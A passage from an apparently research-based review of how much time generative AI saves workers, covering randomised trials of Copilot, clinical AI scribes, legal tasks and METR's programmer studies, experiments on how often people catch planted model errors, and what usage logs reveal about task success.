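People in these early experiments knew which task to use the model for, but at work they have to find that out for themselves. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarises email threads, drafts replies, takes notes in meetings and writes text in Word. They could use it as much as they liked for six months, while Microsoft's software recorded how they spent their time.

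| | Average before | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Teams meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Working in Word, hours a week | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hours from start to finish, document with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Hours from start to finish, document with one author | 158 | +1 | +1 |

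Only the changes in email and in documents with several authors were large enough to rule out chance. The document times include nights and weekends, so finishing three days sooner doesn't mean anyone did three days less work.

The 3.6-hour saving for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, is probably too high. Keen users may differ from others in many ways, so Dillon and colleagues couldn't simply compare the two groups. They in effect divided the 1.3 hours saved per person offered Copilot by the extra share of people who became regular users, which works out at about 36%. This assumes that Copilot saved no time for anyone who used it less often, but more than 90% of the people offered it used it at least once. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that a 2026 revision of the paper spread the saving over a broader group of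 users and put it at about two hours. The estimate for everyone offered Copilot hardly changed, at 1.4 hours.

We may learn little about a working week from a test of one task. In early tests by Microsoft, people caught up on a missed meeting almost four times as fast with Copilot. In the experiment, workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, but spent just as long in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can change how she handles email on her own, but needs her colleagues to agree to shorter meetings. The typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot.

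*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covered 56 of the firms, reported that workers finished documents 12% faster. In the later paper, the average completion time for all documents fell by 3% for everyone offered Copilot, too little to distinguish from chance.

Dillon and colleagues couldn't measure the quality of the work because they couldn't see its content. Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, but a hasty reply that confused a customer would have counted as time saved.

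Two newer experiments found smaller savings than Noy and Zhang's. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people wrote with or without an AI assistant and earned more for either originality or technical quality. The assistant saved them only a modest amount of time, perhaps because they had to read, judge and revise what it wrote. Noy and Zhang's writers also earned more for good work and still saved 40% of their time, so payment for quality can't be the whole explanation. The writers in the 2026 experiment also had to come up with ideas before they could use the assistant, and some earned their bonus for originality, which a model's ordinary draft is unlikely to provide.

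In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), Stewart, Anise and colleagues gave 50 designers and 50 product managers three design tasks to do with or without Figma Make, which builds prototypes from written requests. People who finished the tasks took about 20% less time with the tool, and product managers gained more than designers. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. The comparison also leaves out anyone who gave up, so it could be misleading if people with the tool were more or less likely to finish.

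### Notes for the doctor to sign

Clinical notes are a good test of open-ended text in ordinary work, because doctors write many of them and the hospital's software records how long each takes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or no scribe. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time spent per note by 9.5% compared with no scribe. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which could easily have been chance.

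UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using the AI scribe Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, a drop of 41 seconds. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so the scribe saved only about 23 seconds per note. Comparing Nabla users' times before and after, without the other group, would have overstated the saving as 41 seconds. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a similar case among 3,442 physicians, in which the time per note fell by 0.5 minutes for scribe users and by 0.3 minutes for everyone else.

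These savings are much smaller than the 69% cut in documentation time that *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found in simulated visits. One reason is that the UCLA physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it saved no time in the others, the average saving of 23 seconds works out to about 78 seconds, or roughly 30%, per visit where they used it. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a similar saving of 73 seconds, or 28%, in emergency visits where doctors had chosen to use a scribe. But using a scribe in every visit might save less per visit, because doctors presumably choose the visits where they expect it to help.

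Other studies found somewhat larger savings per day. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* describes a Wisconsin trial that randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using a scribe in week 1, 7 or 13. Their time on notes fell by 21 minutes (per day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*), and the notes were no worse. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* compares more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. The users spent 16 minutes a day less on documentation, a reduction of 10%, but only 13 minutes less in the record system as a whole. Those who used the scribe in more than half their visits saved three times as much documentation time. That study didn't assign scribes at random, so the heavy users may have been people whose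 work suited a scribe.

At 20 patients a day, 23 seconds a note comes to less than eight minutes a day for a physician. The physicians in the UCLA trial also said the scribes' notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies. The recorded times include the time physicians spent correcting the errors they noticed.

### Law students

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. Where it did improve, the weakest students gained most. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 206 law students, also found that AI could make legal work more efficient. Newer models improved the quality of legal work as well as its speed.

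In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, such as writing to a client or drafting a contract. They did two with each tool and two without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. On five of the six tasks, productivity rose by 50% to 130%, equivalent to doing the same work in 33% to 57% less time. The effects were particularly strong for persuasive letters and for analysing the document that opens a lawsuit.

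An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that o1-preview made the students' analysis deeper but introduced some hallucinations. Students who used Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations in their work as students who used no AI. Vincent AI's looking up of sources therefore seems to have prevented extra errors without eliminating the students' gain in speed.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a newer experiment with about 100 students. Those who used AI to draw together a set of legal materials finished faster, and their work was 50% to 70% better. They also did better on the next task, which everyone did without AI. Finally, everyone used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak memos but made some strong ones worse.

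The experiment can't show that good lawyers should keep AI away from their drafts, because everyone used AI for the revision and there was nobody to compare them with. Grades depend partly on luck, so people with unusually high grades tend to do a little worse next time even if nothing has changed. Noy and Zhang could rule this out because half of their writers did both tasks without AI.

### Experienced programmers

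The best-known case of AI slowing people down is METR's experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

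The effect on time was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed, but by chance those tasks were also slightly harder. After Becker and colleagues adjusted for this using the programmers' own estimates, the slowdown was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Code quality was similar with and without AI.

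Programmers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. If they had used it only when it helped, they would have been at least as fast as without it, so part of the slowdown must have come from poor decisions about when to use it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to the code they kept. Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible.

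The programmers were also hard to help because their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, had strict standards, and relied on a lot of unwritten knowledge that only the programmers had. The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first experiment (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (confidence interval: 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

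The true saving was probably larger, because some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off some programmers. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. It saves five hours out of 20, or 25%. If she leaves out three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the experiment covers only seven tasks and measures a saving of two hours out of 14, or 14%.

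Programmers were also less likely to finish tasks they couldn't use AI for, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. It could also have each person work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more people might refuse to take part.

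### Felt and measured savings

Before they started, the programmers in METR's first experiment expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, they expected to need 91 minutes, thought they had needed 96, and actually needed 143. The predictions of experts who hadn't worked on the code were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

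The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. That mistake is harder to notice because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without.

Doctors also seem to overestimate how much time AI saves them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii during a three-month trial of an AI scribe. The share who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 32% to 8%, and most reported saving hours per week. The record system showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, but their recorded work outside clinic hours fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes over a five-day week, which could have been due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the survey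 covered all the clinicians and the recorded times covered only the frequent users, but less frequent users are unlikely to have saved more.

One explanation is that people notice effort more than time. The Hawaiian clinicians rated writing notes as 46% less mentally demanding with the scribe. In the UCLA trial, physicians with DAX saved no detectable time but reported a lower workload than physicians without a scribe. Some of METR's programmers also found working with AI less tiring. If so, these people were partly right about the benefit. A doctor may reasonably want a tool that makes her work less tiring even if it saves no time, as long as her employer doesn't count on her seeing more patients.

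When people say that a model saves them time, it may therefore be helping them in some other way. Yu's participants made a similar mistake before they started, when they overestimated how much time a chatbot would save them.

### Does the kind of task explain the difference?

With a model, the writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment took 40% less time and the programmers in Becker's took 19% longer. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that models save more time on open-ended text than on exact work, because the two groups also differed in how well they knew the work and used models from different years.

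| Trial | Work | Users | Date of trial | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Short business texts | Professionals, on general tasks | Early 2023 | 40% less |
| Dillon and colleagues | Email | Office workers, on their own email | 2023–24 | 11% less for everyone offered it |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Legal tasks | Law students | Late 2024 | Equivalent to 33% to 57% less on five of six tasks |
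| Lukac and colleagues | Clinical notes | Physicians, on their own patients | Late 2024 | 2% to 10% less |
| Becker and colleagues | Code | Programmers, on their own projects | Early 2025 | 19% more |
| METR | Code | Programmers, on their own projects | Late 2025 | 4% to 18% less |

People working on self-contained tasks saved a lot of time whether they were writing prose or code. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which programmers were 56% and 21% faster with AI on tasks the researchers had set. In the first, they wrote a simple web server and could check it with automatic tests. That fits Evans's view that people save time on work they can check quickly.

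Experts doing familiar work saved much less time in either case. Physicians saved 2% to 10% on notes, and the best support workers gained little. METR's programmers still did 21 to 29 percentage points worse than the physicians in early 2025, so expertise doesn't explain the whole gap. By late 2025 the gap had closed or reversed, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the physicians used scribes from a year earlier, and newer scribes might save more.

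Less experienced users benefited more in most of these studies, and also in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which compares estimated time savings across work activities. Someone with 20 years' less experience saved about two percentage points more time. Data analysis and drafting showed some of the largest savings, but handling customer complaints was among the few activities that took longer with AI. Writing the reply is only one part of handling a complaint, and a model can't look for a missing parcel or decide how generous to be.

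A better test would give the same people open-ended and exact tasks with the same model. Choi and Schwarcz (2023) came close to this in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* by giving students law exams with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer, but not their complex essays. The study measured marks rather than time, and the essays were harder as well as more open-ended, so it doesn't settle the matter either. It does show that a model isn't necessarily useful for a task just because the task has many acceptable answers.

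None of these trials timed people who had a model make bookings, issue refunds or take other actions in software. METR's trial came closest, because the programmers' agents could edit files and run commands, but a programmer can usually restore a file more easily than a shop can take back a refund.

### After the clock stops

Most of the tasks in these experiments were short. Noy and Zhang's took about half an hour, and METR's first experiment asked for tasks of no more than two hours. Current agents can work for much longer, and people can run several at once, so timing one person on one task may miss much of both the time saved and the extra checking.

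The timings also leave out errors that surface later. Suppose a physician using Nabla saves 23 seconds per note but leaves one more serious error per hundred notes than she would have made herself. By Lijo's method, she loses time overall if fixing that error takes more than 38 minutes. With 238 physicians over two months, Lukac and colleagues could measure seconds quite precisely, but they would have needed a much more thorough audit to detect such a small difference in errors.

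By the time an experiment appears in a journal, the model it tested is usually out of date. The legal trial with o1-preview ran from October 1 to November 4, 2024, according to its public registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*. The journal published the results in 2026, when o1-preview was no longer a sensible choice for legal work.

Someone who wants to know whether a current model saves her time could copy METR's method by timing her own tasks and tossing a coin before each one to decide whether to use the model. She would need many tasks. With 246 tasks, METR's margin of error was almost 20 percentage points in either direction. With 20 tasks as varied as METR's, it would be around 65 points, so she could detect only a very large saving or loss of time.

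## Experiments on whether people notice a model's mistakes

Researchers measure how many errors people overlook by giving them output that contains known errors, usually ones the researchers planted. Timing experiments don't provide this count.

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it. This tendency is called automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A manager checking a summary can make both kinds, by leaving in a false statement or by failing to notice that the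 model omitted a warning.

The detection rate is the share of errors a person catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. A study should measure both, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because, if 1% of answers are wrong, someone who accepts them all is right 99% of the time without catching any errors.

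### Doctors who got wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given error-free advice. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on those was about 62%.

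The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so the gap may partly reflect how much good advice helped the other group. But wrong advice can also lower people's accuracy below their baseline, as it did in a simulated study of 223 health professionals cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and didn't come from a language model, but many users of language models also start with a few easy jobs that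 go well.

Doctors may rely on a model less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught an error, since the notes would also look the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

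### Checking an answer against its source

A manager checking a summary has an advantage over a doctor facing a difficult diagnosis, because the manager can look up the right answers in the original report. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use a source in this way. In the study, 162 members of the public judged 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's published accuracy and acceptance rates.

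| What people could consult | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with the explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others and were just as confident in their judgements.

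The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong. It sometimes objected anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence about how useful an honest second opinion can be, but it is a good reason to be wary of asking a chatbot why its answer is right.

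Even people with the full article missed a quarter of the errors, some of which were blatant, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. Professionals who are responsible for the result might be more careful.

People did no better on a different task in a small experiment by Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. Twenty-four people from finance, consulting, health care and other fields judged GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could have noticed that the two didn't fit. The study estimates that participants caught 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium-length ones and 31% in long ones. They also rejected 19% to 29% of the correct answers. Friedman and colleagues see a possible advantage for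 medium length, but there were only seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, so the difference may have arisen because some questions were easier than others.

### Is prose easier to check?

Irons and colleagues came close to testing this directly, because the same people checked short facts and longer answers against the same articles. The short facts were where a study took place and what technology it used. The longer answers listed threats to the animal or summarised the findings and recommendations. People were less accurate and less confident on the longer answers, and the model's explanations did harm mainly there. A summary contains more claims to look up, and a reader can't find them all by searching for one word.

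Readers can also miss errors that are evident from the text itself. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 300 human-written reports, each with at least one real error. A report might describe a clear fracture line and then conclude that there was no definite fracture. The radiologists knew they were looking for errors and spent about a minute on each report, but they found and correctly classified only 45% to 67% of the errors. They probably noticed some of the others but misclassified them.

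Readers did better in an older study that *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. The errors included spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups, which may be easier to spot than the errors in Wang's reports.

Omissions are even harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that finding them requires recognising what is absent. It also supports human review, which reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in one study of notes made by speech recognition. But review can be slow. In a simulation, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft, as long as the UCLA physicians had spent on a whole note before they got a scribe.

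Programmers have an easier time when they have good tests. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory course who asked GPT-4o-mini to write short programs. Whenever the model wrote a correct program, the software tried to replace it with a version that ran but contained a small bug. The students then ran the tests and saw that one had failed. They edited the code directly more often after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own request, and their next attempt succeeded more often. But the students already knew from the failed test that something was wrong and had to find the cause, so the result doesn't show how many of the bugs they would have noticed by reading the code.

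None of these experiments tested whether people notice a bad tone. A shop owner probably notices a rude sentence as soon as she reads it, but a reply that promises $400 instead of $40 reads as smoothly as the correct one. Even for letters, physicians may spend more time editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient than they would need to write it, according to a study described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

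So prose is easy to check for style and for facts the reader already knows. Other facts in prose are harder to check than exact work that has a good test. Exact work without a test may be no easier to check than those facts, as with any of the bookkeeper's entries that her totals don't cover.

### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

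| What came with the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, but they added about 11 seconds per question when the model was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, perhaps because people had to resolve the conflict between the answer and the source. Automation bias only partly explains the low figures in the last column, since many people would have got these questions wrong without the model.

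People opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had one. The paragraphs in Irons's experiment may have worked so well because they showed readers the evidence without their having to open a link. With the paragraphs, people spent 13 seconds less per answer than with the full article and caught at least as many errors. They also raised more false alarms, probably because the three paragraphs sometimes lacked the evidence for a correct answer.

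An explanation can help people notice a wrong answer if it contradicts itself. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants did better on wrong answers with contradictions like this.

People can't rely on feeling unsure to know when to check a model's answer more closely. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people were more confident when the model was wrong than when it was right, and they spent less time on those questions (63 seconds instead of 71). The wrong answers may have matched what they already believed.

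### Highlights and warnings

Software can also mark the sentences most likely to be wrong. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional company documents, using a model's summary-like answers and, if they wished, the documents. Many of the model's answers contained one or two planted errors. People answered 78% of the questions correctly without highlighting and 84% when suspicious sentences were highlighted in one colour. With different colours for contradictions and unsupported claims, they got 88% right but took about 11% longer than with one colour, and the extra gain could have been chance. Adding written explanations brought no measurable improvement, though participants ranked that version as the most useful.

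These highlights were unusually good. GPT-5, which had produced both the text and the highlights, flagged every planted error and wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct sentences. By comparison, the commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested missed a third of unsupported claims. When Kamei and colleagues deliberately reversed some labels, accuracy was 79% on the affected items and 90% on the others. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but a reader who trusts highlights will naturally spend less time on the sentences without them.

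A general warning is the simplest aid and seems to help the least. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how they took its advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, because it told people what to check. Statements of uncertainty about a particular answer can also reduce overreliance, according to research cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). These statements take seconds to read but help only if the model is less certain when it is wrong.

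Forming your own opinion first also helps. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to a model when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. A doctor can often form an opinion in a moment, but the manager would have to read the 20-page report first.

### A second model

A second model is much better than a person at finding some errors. On Wang's 300 reports, the model Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, taking about six seconds per report. In the hospital's full set of 95,582 reports, 4.6% contained an error, and nine in ten of the reports Qwen3 flagged did, so a person would waste little time on false alarms. However, all of these errors were visible in the text, and Qwen3 couldn't have detected that a report overlooked a tumour on the scan.

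Code review shows the same limit. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every attempt, including a mistake in the rule for leap years. For bugs that took knowledge of the business to find, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five AI reviews of it raised concerns about whether the data were sorted, then concluded that the code was correct. With only five bugs per experiment, the exact rates mean little, but a reviewer who doesn't know the firm's rules would understandably miss a violation of them.

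A model reviewing code can also identify a defect in its comments and still approve the change. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found that Claude Haiku, at one setting, accepted 28 wrong changes to programs, and that 16 of those reviews had identified the defect. Someone who read only the verdicts would have missed all 28 wrong changes. Reading the comments takes longer, but it would have given them a chance to catch those 16.

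### When the detection rate halves

The break-even calculation assumed that the person catches every bad output. Suppose instead that the manager sometimes misses errors. She needs 60 minutes to read the report and write the summary herself. With a model, she spends two minutes on the request and ten on checking. A quarter of the drafts contain a serious error, which takes five minutes to correct if she notices it and six hours of other people's time if she doesn't. These figures are illustrative.

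If she catches 80% of the errors, roughly the rate in Irons's experiment with paragraphs, the expected time is

12 + 0.25 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 360) = 31 minutes,

a saving of 29 minutes. If she catches 40%, roughly the rate with explanations, it is

12 + 0.25 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 360) = 66.5 minutes,

and the model now costs more time than it saves. Halving the detection rate has tripled the number of missed errors, from 20% of all errors to 60%. To break even, she now needs 78% of the drafts to be free of serious errors, instead of 37%.

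She would finish her own part in about 13 minutes either way, so she might never find out that she was losing time for the office. If she knew her quick check was this poor, she could spend 40 minutes reading the whole report instead. If she then caught 95% of the errors, the expected time would be about 48 minutes, which is longer than with a good ten-minute check but 12 minutes shorter than writing the summary herself.

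## Records of use and surveys at work

Usage logs are the best evidence of which tasks people choose to give to models. They contain far less about how the work turned out, because most of that happens after the conversation ends. For example, a manager who doesn't notice the errors in a model's summaries will probably use it again next week, and both jobs will appear in the log to have gone well.

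### What people ask for

In 2025, Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5 sort ChatGPT messages by topic and purpose. Writing was the most common use at work, accounting for about 40% of work messages, according to the United Nations University. Practical guidance came second with 24%. Two thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to change or comment on text the user had supplied, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it. If the same share holds at work, such requests made up about 27% of work messages.

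It is sensible to ask a language model to work on an email you wrote yourself. The email already supplies the facts, so the request can be short, and you can compare the result with a text you know well. Someone who asks for a translation of a letter she can't read can't make that comparison.

Technical help fell from 18% of work messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. The March report of the Economic Index, Anthropic's (2026) series on how people use Claude, describes coding tasks moving out of the chat service and into more automated workflows. Chat logs don't include that work, so the drop doesn't mean programmers were giving up on AI, and the logs may understate how much exact work people hand over.

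Surveys of office workers have found similar results. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), users of Microsoft 365 Copilot rated it most useful for gathering information, analysis and writing text. They were mostly neutral about creative and media work, and found it little help with learning or networking. Creative work has at least as many acceptable outputs as a business report, so the ratings evidently depend on other things too. These ratings are also only opinions about usefulness, and users may have missed some of the errors.

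### How a conversation becomes a success rate

Users seldom say whether an answer was any good, so researchers have to infer it. The most direct evidence is a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Working with AI* (2025) analysed about 100,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. It compared satisfaction across work activities using another 100,000 conversations in which the user had clicked one of the buttons. It used this second sample only for that comparison, because people who click may be very different from people who don't.

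The bias can be large. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, but 2% of them click thumbs-up, while 10% of the 200 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. That makes 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so a service that satisfied 80% of its users gets a 44% approval rate.

Another method is to have a judge, usually a model, read the conversation and decide whether the assistant finished the task. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Copilot at work, rates each activity as not complete, partially complete or complete, and counts only "complete" as success. It also separates the user's goals from Copilot's actions, and found an average of 1.68 goals and 3.26 actions per conversation. Someone preparing a bid might have Copilot look up a rule, explain it and draft a paragraph, and still not have a usable bid even if Copilot completes all three.

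A judge who sees only the conversation can rate the model's success too low or too high. A draft that needs one more sentence may count as partially complete, and so as a failure, though the user can add the sentence in ten seconds. A summary with a wrong figure looks complete if the user thanks the model and leaves. A user who stops replying could have got what she wanted or given up, and one who makes a follow-up request could have received a bad answer or one good enough to be worth improving.

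These mistakes can reverse a comparison between two kinds of task. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of complaint replies and 70% of ledgers. If the owner objects in the conversation to 80% of the bad replies, because he dislikes the tone, the log shows a success rate of 76%. If he objects there to only 30% of the bad ledgers, because most mistakes come to light at the end of the month, the log shows 91%, even though the model is no more reliable on ledgers.

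### Longer tasks in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's January 2026 report found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. This agrees with METR's tests and the expert ratings collected by Mertens and colleagues. Anthropic has to estimate both Claude's success and the human time, so its finding isn't fully independent confirmation.

More complex tasks may still be better to hand over. Anthropic measured complexity by the years of schooling a person would need to understand the work. As complexity rose, the estimated speed-up grew faster than the success rate fell, so it was still larger for complex tasks after a correction for failures. But users do much of the checking after the conversation, where Anthropic can't see it, and complex work probably needs more checking.

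The March report adds that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. Anthropic attributes this to habits and strategies these users have developed. Some of the difference in success could also come from disappointed users leaving. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 50%, for an average of 65%. If four fifths of the less successful half give up, the average among those who remain rises to 75% without anyone improving.

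In its June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked "visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions". In April, it had started a survey asking users how AI was changing their work.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents finish tasks for the company's own researchers without human help. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems but only 25% of requests to write the software that runs a finished model for its users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

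Monitoring runs and working on code that serves models both involve software, so "coding" is too broad a category for predicting success. Monitoring may be easier partly because many runs have no problem, and an agent succeeds on those by reporting none. Code that serves models has to work with a lot of other software, and one faulty part can stop the rest from working.

On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By the break-even rule, a researcher who delegates a three-hour task at a 46% success rate saves time if writing the request and checking the result together take less than 83 minutes. For a six-hour task at 35%, the limit is 126 minutes. The longer task fails more often but leaves more time for checking, so it could be the better one to delegate if its checking time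 doesn't grow as fast as the limit.

These limits are too pessimistic because they assume that the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch. A task that needed one hint doesn't count as finished without help, even if the hint took only a minute. In a September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

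In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out the uncertain outcomes. If a third of the outcomes were uncertain, a measured success rate of 60% could mean a true rate between 40% and 73%. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison between March and October, so the exclusions may matter less for the newer figures.

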